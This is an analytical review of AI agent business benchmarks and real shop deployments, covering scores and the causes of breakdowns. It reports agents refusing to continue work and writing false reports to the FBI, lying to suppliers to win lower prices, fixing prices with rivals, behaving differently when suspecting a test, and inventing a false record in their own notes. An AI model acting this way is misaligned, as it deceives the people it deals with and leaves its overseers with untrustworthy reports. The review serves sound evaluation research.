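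OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using search results about the real companies. A formula determined sales. For each product, GPT-4o set a normal price, a normal level of daily sales and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above normal would cut sales by 20%. The simulation also adjusted sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise. The wholesalers had no instructions to cheat, and the agent never had to deal with customers.

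Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skipped to the next morning. A run ended after 2,000 messages, a limit the agent wasn't told about, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold products at wholesale price.

The harness was a basic loop. At each step the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, and everything older was dropped without being summarized. To compensate, the agent could save information in a scratchpad, a key-value store that retrieved entries by name, and a vector database that found entries with a similar meaning. Whenever the model answered without calling a tool, the harness sent it the same one-line reminder to continue its mission by using its tools.

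Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of elapsed time. Most of those tokens were probably the same text read repeatedly. If the model wrote half of the 2,000 messages, the harness called it about 1,000 times, and with up to 30,000 tokens of history per call, the total could reach 30 million.

### Scores

| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day window filled |
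|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 47 |
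| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 | 111 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini beat the human on average, and each sold nothing in at least one run. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs and o3-mini in four. Five runs are too few to say which was more reliable, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

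In its best run, Sonnet tracked the remaining stock and daily sales of each product, and noticed that sales rose at weekends. It kept to the same daily routine throughout. But it ordered new products when the machine ran low even though it had plenty in storage, so a good part of its wealth was unsold goods. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

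Net worth is a poor measure of coherence, because an agent that does nothing loses only the $2 fee per simulated day. An agent that stops calling tools doesn't pay even that, because simulated time stops advancing. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $571.85 even though four of its five runs failed within a few days without a sale. GPT-4o kept selling until day 65 on average but finished with much less. The day sales stopped and the records of individual runs are better evidence of coherence.

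### The delivery that had not arrived

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the sub-agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could come later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have fixed this by simply waiting for the email announcing the delivery, or by checking the storage again in the afternoon.

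In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent treated the error as a breakdown of the whole system. It had also misread the rules, thinking the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It had enough money to pay the fees for more than 200 days. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and soon afterwards it wrote to a nonexistent executive team. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

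The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept deducting the $2 fee. The agent, which had wrongly concluded that the business was closed, treated the charge as theft. It complained to many departments, and at message 359 it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue, it refused on the grounds that the business was dead and only crimes were occurring. Later replies imitated entries in a federal crime database, and one declared the business physically non-existent under the laws of the universe. The run continued to message 1,076, but the agent did not try to sell anything again.

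*Beyond pass@1* later defined a meltdown as a shift from wrong but coherent behaviour to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. The Sonnet run fits this definition well. Up to the first email to the FBI, most of its steps made some sense if one accepted that the delivery was missing and the business had closed. What it wrote after that doesn't make sense even on those premises.

The worst-scoring o3-mini run began with the same mistake about a delivery and a long search for someone who could fix it. From about message 758, the agent kept writing that it would now advance to the next day with the right tool, but it never called the tool in the required format. The harness kept sending its reminder, and the agent kept replying with nearly the same sentence for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Unlike Sonnet, which had abandoned its task, o3-mini still had a sensible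 next action but could no longer carry it out. A harness could have caught this failure by counting the messages since the last valid tool call.

Other agents stuck to their first explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, just before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier daily, shortening its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent blamed poor sales on the location and began looking into permits for a new one, although sales were poor because it had not worked out how to stock the machine.

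A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did recover. At message 245 it declared that the business had failed, and for more than 700 messages it did nothing useful, at one point begging for something else to do. Around message 1,000 it began writing a third-person story about itself listlessly checking its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then told the sub-agent to try again, and made some sales. The agent had had access to this information for a long time and needed no new skill to use it.

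The harness may have made recovery harder. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the repeated reminder might be one reason agents failed, though he thought a model that a reminder could confuse was a long way from superintelligence. The agent's refusals also filled its context window, which may have led to more refusals, as wrong sums led to more wrong sums in Sinha's experiments. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them by changing the reminder or clearing the refusals from the window. Agents from 2026 seem to respond differently to ordinary errors. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that they keep looking for ways to finish the task, sometimes harmful ones.

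### Early failures and late ones

Runs that failed at the first delivery are weak evidence that running time was the problem. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8 on average, and most Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed very early. The agents reached a step that was harder than the designers intended, misread it and could not recover. A short test with one order and one late delivery would probably have exposed the same weakness.

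The runs that traded for months and then declined are more relevant, because those agents had already shown they could do every part of the job. Daily tool use fell for all models after about day 120. Some of the average decline came from runs ending, but o3-mini also skipped from day to day for long stretches without restocking or writing to suppliers, and its net worth fell from around day 150. A constant risk of error could still explain some of the late stops, since every order was another chance to misread a delivery.

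Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the idleness either. Backlund and Petersson varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini and found that removing it did not increase sales. Without a fee, the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100, and starting with only $100 cut sales sharply.

### Was a full context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. For each model, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the history first filled the 30,000-token window. If full windows had caused the breakdowns, models whose windows filled later should have kept selling longer. Across the nine models, the two days were only weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.167.

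That number depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Its mean and worst results are identical for both units sold and net worth, as if they came from one run instead of five. Across the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Also leaving out Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose window filled unusually early, raises it to about 0.84. Someone who saw only the eight models without Gemini 2.0 Pro could conclude that full windows caused the breakdowns.

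But the higher figure doesn't establish this, because both quantities are counted in simulated days and models use tokens at different rates. Suppose two agents each stop selling after 45,000 tokens of history, for a reason unrelated to the window. One uses 1,000 tokens per simulated day, so its window fills on day 30 and its sales stop on day 45. The other uses 500 tokens per day, so its window fills on day 60 and its sales stop on day 90. The correlation across agents like these would be perfect, even though the window had no effect on when sales stopped.

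The simulated clock could also distort the comparison in another way. An agent that breaks down and writes only plain text stays on the same simulated day while its messages keep filling the context window. The window then seems to fill at about the time sales stop, even if it was half empty when the breakdown began. This may partly explain why the gap between the two events was only two days for Gemini 1.5 Pro and three for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A fair test would need the message number of each event in each run, and would compare runs of the same model.

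The gaps between the window filling and sales stopping are stronger evidence than the correlation. The input stops growing once the window is full, but Sonnet's sales continued for another 51 days on average, and o3-mini's for another 34. Growing input therefore can't be what stopped them. Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its window was full, so a full window wasn't necessary for failure either.

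According to the paper, models generally stalled well after their windows filled. This is true of Sonnet and o3-mini, but three of the other seven stalled within a week of that point and two stalled before it. Once a window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an unpaid order or a supplier's account number could disappear on any later day. If such losses happened at a steady rate, they would produce stalls long after the window filled. The delays between windows filling and models stalling therefore rule out growing input as the sole cause, but they don't rule out forgetting. The records of the failed deliveries are stronger evidence against forgetting, since the agents had the expected date and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

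Backlund and Petersson also point out that 30,000 tokens was far below these models' limits of 100,000 to 2 million, but a model can lose accuracy well before it reaches its limit. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens of blank space into short problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on school mathematics and by 1 point on multiple-choice questions, and did not change when it only had to add up a few numbers. Smaller open models lost much more. A loss of a few points can't by itself explain a letter to the FBI, but over a thousand steps it would create many more chances for a first mistake.

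The founders have since given a different account. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Backlund said that almost the main takeaway from the experiment was that very full context windows crashed the models, at a time when AI companies were not really training for long inputs. He offered no new data, and Petersson confirmed in the same interview that the window had a constant size. The published evidence still favours the paper's more cautious claim that growing input can't be the whole explanation.

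### Smaller and larger windows

Changing the size of the context window is a more direct test, because a larger window should help if forgetting is the main problem. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, with five runs of each. The agents with larger windows did worse, and even those with 10,000 tokens deteriorated over time.

This result is weak evidence. With the standard window, GPT-4o mini increased its net worth in only two of its five runs, so one lucky run could change the average a lot. A larger window also lets the agent keep more of the facts it needs but makes it find them among more irrelevant text, and the balance between these effects might differ for a stronger model. The researchers didn't repeat the test with Sonnet or o3-mini, the models whose late stalls most need explaining.

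Agents with 10,000-token windows used the memory stores about as much as those with 60,000, although a smaller window should give an agent more reason to write things down. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, and never read any of it back. Each summary may still have helped while it remained in the window, but once it dropped out, the saved copy was useless because Sonnet never looked for it. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what a well-used external memory could do. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent that kept its notes properly could in theory manage with a very short window.

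### One human for comparison

The human baseline was one person who ran the business for five hours through a chat interface, with no more information than the models had. They used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, negotiated prices and tried many products to see what sold. Unlike Sonnet, they didn't notice that sales varied by day of the week. They got through 67 simulated days and were still selling at the end.

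The human's total of $844.05 is hard to compare with the models' scores because the models had more simulated days. Petersson later agreed that earnings per day might be more informative, since nobody had told the models about the limit on messages. The human made a profit of about $5 a day. Going by the paper's averages, Sonnet made roughly $14 a day and o3-mini roughly $4, so o3-mini's lead over the human seems to come from running for more days.

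Comparing the human's only run with the worst of a model's five is also unfair, because more runs give more chances of a bad one. When asked, the person thought it very unlikely that they would ever go bankrupt, however often they played. This is plausible, since most adults would naturally wait a few hours for a late delivery, but one beginner's five hours can't show how often people fail at this job, or whether someone who had to do it for 200 simulated days would also get bored and start skipping ahead. Anthropic saw the benchmark as a test of whether models could work for days or weeks without human help, and next gave an agent a real shop to run.

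## Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench: newer models over a simulated year or more

The strongest models no longer seem to have the breakdowns that ended so many runs in early 2025. On its *Vending-Bench 2* web page, Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate for the whole simulated year, with no sign of decline. In the first version of the benchmark, Backlund and Petersson found that every model's daily tool use fell after about day 120.

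This is progress, but it also changes what the benchmark measures. If agents reliably get through the year, their final balances depend mostly on how good their decisions were, so two agents that are equally able to keep working can end up thousands of dollars apart.

### A year with dishonest suppliers

The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine. The run lasts 365 simulated days but, as in the first version, can end early if the agent doesn't pay its fees. The score is the agent's bank balance on the last day. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a good agent should let its stock run down as the year ends. Unlike in the first version, the agent knows all this from the start.

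Andon Labs also made the business messier, drawing on the real vending machines it had run by then. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and then try to switch to a worse one, and honest suppliers bargain too. Deliveries can be late, a supplier that the agent has used for months can go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand refunds.

The agent has better memory tools, including proper notes and reminders. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark and its instructions, the context window holds 69,000 tokens and the harness trims it automatically. The first version's window held 30,000 tokens, less than half as many, but even the larger window holds far less than a year of trading produces. The agent also pays $100 for every million tokens it writes, so deliberating at length costs it money.

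Andon Labs says a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens, but most of these are probably tokens that the model rereads at each step. Writing 60 million tokens at $100 per million would cost the agent $6,000, more than some well-known models have left at the end of the year.

Scores from the two versions of Vending-Bench aren't comparable, because the rules, the harness and the scoring all changed. The reminders and the larger context window may also explain some of the improvement in how long models stay coherent. But models run on the second version face much the same test, so differences in their scores are mostly due to the models.

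### Scores up to September 2026

These are average final balances for agents that ran the business alone, over five or six runs each. The last column compares them with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could reach in a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Model | Mean final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
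| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, comes from Futurism, which compared it with Opus 4.6 when Opus took the lead. The record almost tripled in less than a year. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive record holders and gets a gain of $822 a month. At that rate, reaching $63,000 would take nearly five more years, but progress may not follow a straight line.

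The $63,000 is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, and no person has shown they can earn it. It still suggests that even the best agents miss most of the available money. These agents work steadily all year, so breakdowns are unlikely to explain the shortfall.

Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 made about half as much as the older Opus 4.7. The order of models with similar scores means little. For example, Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the leaderboard gives margins of about $2,100 for Opus 5 and $1,200 for Opus 4.7.

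### The competitive Arena

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, explains that the agents know their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are, because they use human pseudonyms.

Reports have mixed up the solo and competitive versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over a year of competition, partly by breaking agreements with rival agents. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure among the results for solo runs, which have no rival agents. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished second in the Arena round of July 24, 2026, with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3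 with about $3,200.

Arena scores are lower than solo scores because the agents share customers and undercut each other. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other, they averaged $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930, which was 27%, 12% and 25% less than each had made alone. An Arena score also depends on who else was playing, so it is an even weaker measure than a solo score of how well an agent stays coherent over a year.

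### Why the balance no longer isolates coherence

An agent that bargains badly all year and one that bargains well but breaks down can get similar leaderboard scores, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a machine sells 40 drinks a day at $2.50 each, with a $2 daily fee. An agent that buys the drinks for $1.00 each makes $58 a day, or $21,170 in a year. An agent that pays $2.00 makes $18 a day, or $6,570 in a year. A third agent also pays $1.00 but breaks down after day 120 and never sells anything again. It makes $6,960 by then and loses $490 in fees over the rest of the year, which leaves $6,470.

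In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs investigated why Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000, more than Opus 4.6's average final balance, to a supplier that kept selling it a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. These are failures of judgment and bargaining that an agent could make in its first week.

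Other failures look more like a loss of coherence. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". An agent with several versions of its plan can easily act on an old one.

Andon Labs then ran Opus 4.8 again with its reasoning set to "High" instead of "Max". It did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. On Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did on High, or as Opus 4.7 did on Max. It therefore filled its context window sooner, and the harness compacted (summarized) its history more than twice as many times. Andon Labs suspects that the extra compactions made the model forget more.

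This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, more reasoning at each step can make an agent less coherent over a year. But the reasoning setting affects every decision the model makes, as well as how often its history is compacted. A better test would keep the setting on Max and enlarge the context window until compactions were as rare as on High.

Fable 5's results also suggest that compaction doesn't explain low scores in general. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model scored in roughly the same band at every reasoning setting, well below Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8's lower score may have another cause. According to a post on X that Backlist reproduces, Anthropic's own report on Opus 4.8 explains the lower score, and weak resistance to hostile agents was one of the model's failings.

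### Lies that earn money

Dishonesty can also raise the score, at least in single deals. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused, and the new supplier matched it. An agent that won't lie like this pays more for the same soda, however well it keeps track of its business. Refusing refunds also raises the final balance, whether or not the customers deserved them.

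Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window when the model made the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. An agent that has forgotten the real price can send the same email as one that is bluffing and get the same discount, so this kind of memory failure can raise the score.

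Honesty doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.8 made less money. Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals in the Arena, though less often than those models did. But falling for scams and leaving a machine empty have nothing to do with being honest. Refusing to bluff might explain part of the gap in negotiated prices, and Andon Labs doesn't say how much.

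The other models don't show a simple link between lying and score either. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in the table and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second and lied to suppliers. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer, and in the Arena it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 when run alone and finished last of three in the Arena. Lying can help an agent in a negotiation, but models differ so much in other skills that lying doesn't determine their ranking.

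### Models that recognize the test

A low score can also come from an agent's beliefs about its situation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a November post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 spent the year suspecting that it was being tested. The model recalled from the original paper how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly, ordered quantities too small to get wholesale prices, and ranked twelfth.

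Fable 5.2 correctly believed that it was in a simulation and that some of its troubles were there by design. Its beliefs also seem to have stayed consistent over the year, so it's hard to call this incoherence. The report implies, but doesn't establish, that suspicion was the reason for the small orders. If it was, the same model might run a real shop more boldly. The same suspicion might also make it behave worse in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

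### CEO-Bench

Running a vending machine is also fairly forgiving, because once an agent has found decent suppliers, it can make money by repeating the same routine. *CEO-BENCH*, by Princeton researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), sets out to test agents on a business where this isn't enough. It simulates NovaMind, a company that sells software by subscription. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs the company for 500 simulated days. The score is the cash it has at the end, and the run stops if cash falls below zero.

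The agent writes Python programs to use 34 tools and a database with 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and server capacity, and negotiates with large customers. The simulator contains 26 customer groups, and the agent can discover some of them only through paid market research. It never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network.

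Spending usually comes before income. A research project takes an uncertain number of days, and a quality problem may show up only when customers decide whether to renew. Meanwhile, competitors improve, the economy goes through cycles, and customers' tastes drift. The best run by any model was Fable 5's, in which cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. An agent that stopped investing because of the early loss would have missed that growth.

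Fixed formulas determine nearly all outcomes in CEO-Bench, so bluffing is much less useful than in Vending-Bench. Chen and colleagues chose this design partly because a language model playing a supplier, as in Vending-Bench, can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

CEO-Bench's harness differs from Andon Labs' in a way that matters for coherence. The researchers wrote their own because two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, didn't manage context reliably enough for 500 days in early runs. Their harness resets the context at the start of every simulated week, about 70 times in a full run. After each reset, the model sees only its instructions and a memory file it can edit, though it can also reopen files it has saved and query the database. It can take any number of steps within a week.

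### Results and the rule-based program

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. These are some of the results:

| Operator | Bankrupt runs | Final cash, best run | Mean days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | – | $15,756,408 | 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
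| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $70,620 | 414 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $43,598 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 36 |

Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The agents mostly kept producing valid tool calls and sensible database queries, so they didn't fail the way o3-mini had, by repeating one sentence for 1,300 messages.

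Ranking models by their best run hides how unreliable they were. GPT-5.6 Sol is second in the table with $11 million, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. The mean survival times imply that Opus 4.8's one bankruptcy came on about day 134, Opus 4.7's on about day 243, and Fable 5's on about day 385. Three runs are too few to estimate a hazard rate, but Fable 5's bankruptcy shows that an agent could still fail after surviving a simulated year.

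Surviving all 500 days isn't much of an achievement in itself either. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even in their best runs they lost between 63% and 96% of their starting money.

A simple program with no language model beat every agent. It sets prices once, focuses on a single group of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. Each day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group and $750 on advertising to them. It ignores social media, does no market research and never negotiates.

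The comparison favors the program. The researchers tried 24 versions of it and reported the best, on the same random seed as the agents' runs. They also gave it the most effective advertising channel for its customers, taken from the simulator's own table, whereas the agents had to work this out from sales data. The result therefore shows that an operator who already knows the right customers and channel can make $15.8 million by doing almost the same thing for 500 days, but not that running NovaMind is easy for a newcomer. The hard part seems to be finding a good plan, or keeping to it when early losses make it look bad.

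The researchers loosely estimate that the most anyone could earn is $2.2 billion. They assume that an operator wins and keeps almost every customer in all 26 groups, then cut the result by about half to allow for friction, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much room there is to improve.

CEO-Bench also ranks the models differently from Vending-Bench 2. Opus 4.7 earned more than both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Vending-Bench 2, but its best run in CEO-Bench made far less than theirs. If both benchmarks mainly measured how well a model stays coherent over a long run, the same models would probably do best in both. The harnesses differ, and luck can strongly affect results with three runs per model, but it seems more likely that the two businesses reward different skills. Vending-Bench 2 favours an agent that haggles well and keeps its machine full, while CEO-Bench favours one that reads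 data well and invests before the returns are visible.

### A shorter run and a weaker competitor

Chen and colleagues also gave agents only 50 days and told them to maximize their cash by the end. No model they tested finished above its starting balance. They conclude that most models coordinate decisions poorly even towards a short-term goal, which would mean that the length of the full run isn't the main problem.

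The shorter run is harder to interpret than it seems. Investments in NovaMind pay back slowly, and even the best full run was showing a large loss on day 30. Making a profit in 50 days may have been impossible. If so, the right decision was to spend as little as possible, and an agent that invested anyway misjudged the timing, which it would also have done with a fresh context window. Either way, the losses came too early to be the result of a year of accumulated confusion.

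Changing the competition had a clearer effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, weaker competitors generally led to better results, and removing all competitors made the task much easier. The number of days stayed the same, so much of the difficulty comes from responding to a changing market.

Some differences between models also appeared almost immediately. Each week, the agents had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all three of which went bankrupt in every run. The two stronger models also put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each group. Agents that misjudge their finances in the first month have a skill problem, whether or not they also lose coherence later.

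### Growing passivity

Some Claude models became passive, which is the behavior that looks most like a decline over time. Chen and colleagues compared the memos that three Claude models wrote during their best runs. Fable 5 kept changing its approach until the end. Opus 4.8 tried many things at first, then did less once it had built up a cash reserve. Opus 4.7 narrowed its options much earlier and repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its money.

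Doing less can be the right decision near the end of a run. Only the cash on day 500 counts, and customers pay every 30 days, so there is little time to earn back money spent on attracting new ones in the last few weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 in its best run and still ended with $11.3 million. Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers, but by about the middle of the simulation. It planned to collect what it could from the business it had built, but apparently did so hundreds of days too early.

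Late activity did not add much money either. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its remaining income under several assumptions about how many customers would leave, which shows that it was still following its business closely after more than 60 context resets. It had about $12.59 million at the time and finished a month later with $12.63 million, an increase of a third of one percent.

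Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. Its memos are consistent with each other, and it stuck to a cautious plan, so it was coherent in the ordinary sense. But coherence also means staying consistent with the facts. Its plan was to protect its cash by waiting, yet it lost money steadily and finished with 7% of what it was given. Those losses should have counted against waiting. One could call this a failure to revise a plan, which falls between bad strategy and lost coherence.

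The model started each week with an empty context window, so months of accumulated text can't have made it passive. The cause must lie in the state of the company, the model's judgment of that state, or the contents of its memory file and other saved notes. The notes could matter a good deal. If the model writes in a bad week that waiting is safest, it will read that note the next week without remembering the alternatives it considered. It may then keep waiting, much as the models in Sinha's experiment continued a record full of errors.

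Researchers could test which explanation is right by copying the company as it stood on day 250 and giving it to a fresh instance of the same model, once with the old notes and once without. If the instance without notes also decided to wait, the passivity would come from the model's business judgment. If it started investing again, the notes would be the cause. Chen and colleagues didn't run this test. Poor judgment seems more likely for now because the rest of their evidence points to differences in skill, but the memos alone aren't enough to confirm it.

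How active an agent is also depends on its harness. Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. Both agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than they did in the researchers' simple harness. The researchers suspect this was because the tools' built-in instructions are written for software engineering. An agent that seems to neglect its business may therefore be following instructions meant for coding.

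## Real shops and businesses run by agents for weeks or months

In a simulated business, the days pass as fast as the agent can act, but an agent running a real shop may wait hours for anything to happen and then have to answer a question about an order from three weeks ago. It also deals with people who buy things, make deliveries and try to talk it into discounts.

Real businesses show how an agent would do in a job better than simulations do, but it's harder to tell from them why an agent fails, because nobody can run the same month twice. Real businesses also have human helpers, who can keep a business going after a mistake that would have ended a simulated run.

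### Project Vend's first month

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for products, set prices and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler. A month of history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things like its cash balance.

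The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes that it would sell at a loss. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. An agent could make any of these mistakes on its first day of running a shop.

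The discounts are better evidence of a coherence problem. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The decision may have dropped out of the context window without Claudius looking it up, or Claudius may have known about it and given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, but also says that learning and memory were substantial challenges. If the decision was in the context window when Claudius gave a discount, forgetting wasn't the cause. Anthropic doesn't report checking this.

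### The episode around April 1

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, a person who didn't exist. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius, alarmed, tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

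Then it noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting with security, which never happened, where someone told it that it had been modified as an April Fool's joke to believe it was human. It gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

As in the worst Vending-Bench runs, Claudius defended one false belief by adding more. Unlike the agents that misread their first delivery, it had already shown it could do the ordinary work. It also recovered within about a day, but it did so by inventing an explanation, which left a false record in its notes. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. The set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack, but this had been true from the start. One episode in one month shows that such breaks can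 happen in a real deployment, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

### The second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs then rebuilt much of the operation while it kept running. They replaced the old model with Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, and wrote new instructions. They gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. They added two more agents. Seymour Cash was a chief executive meant to pressure Claudius to perform, and Clothius designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise.

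Results got much better. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London.

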